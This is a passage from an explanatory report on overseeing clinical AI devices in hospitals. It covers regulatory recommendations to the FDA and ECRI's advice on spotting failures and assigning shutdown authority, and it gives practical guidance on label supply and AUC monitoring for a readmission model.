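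Federal rules for the newest models are still being developed. In October 2026 the American Hospital Association sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommendations on possible frameworks for medical devices that use generative AI (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). The nonprofit ECRI plans to work with the FDA on tracking how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals buying such devices to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. A department can write down both decisions before the silent run starts.

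Monitoring also needs a steady supply of labels, which *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* identifies as the main practical difficulty. For readmission, the hospital's records provide the labels after 30 days. But the ward with 2,000 discharges would see only about 18 readmissions a month, so a drop in AUC from .75 to .65 in one month could easily be chance. Calculating AUC over six months at a time would make more sense, with weekly checks for simpler faults such as empty notes or a sudden change in the number of alarms. For a model that extracts facts from notes, someone has to keep labelling a small random sample for as long as the department uses the model.
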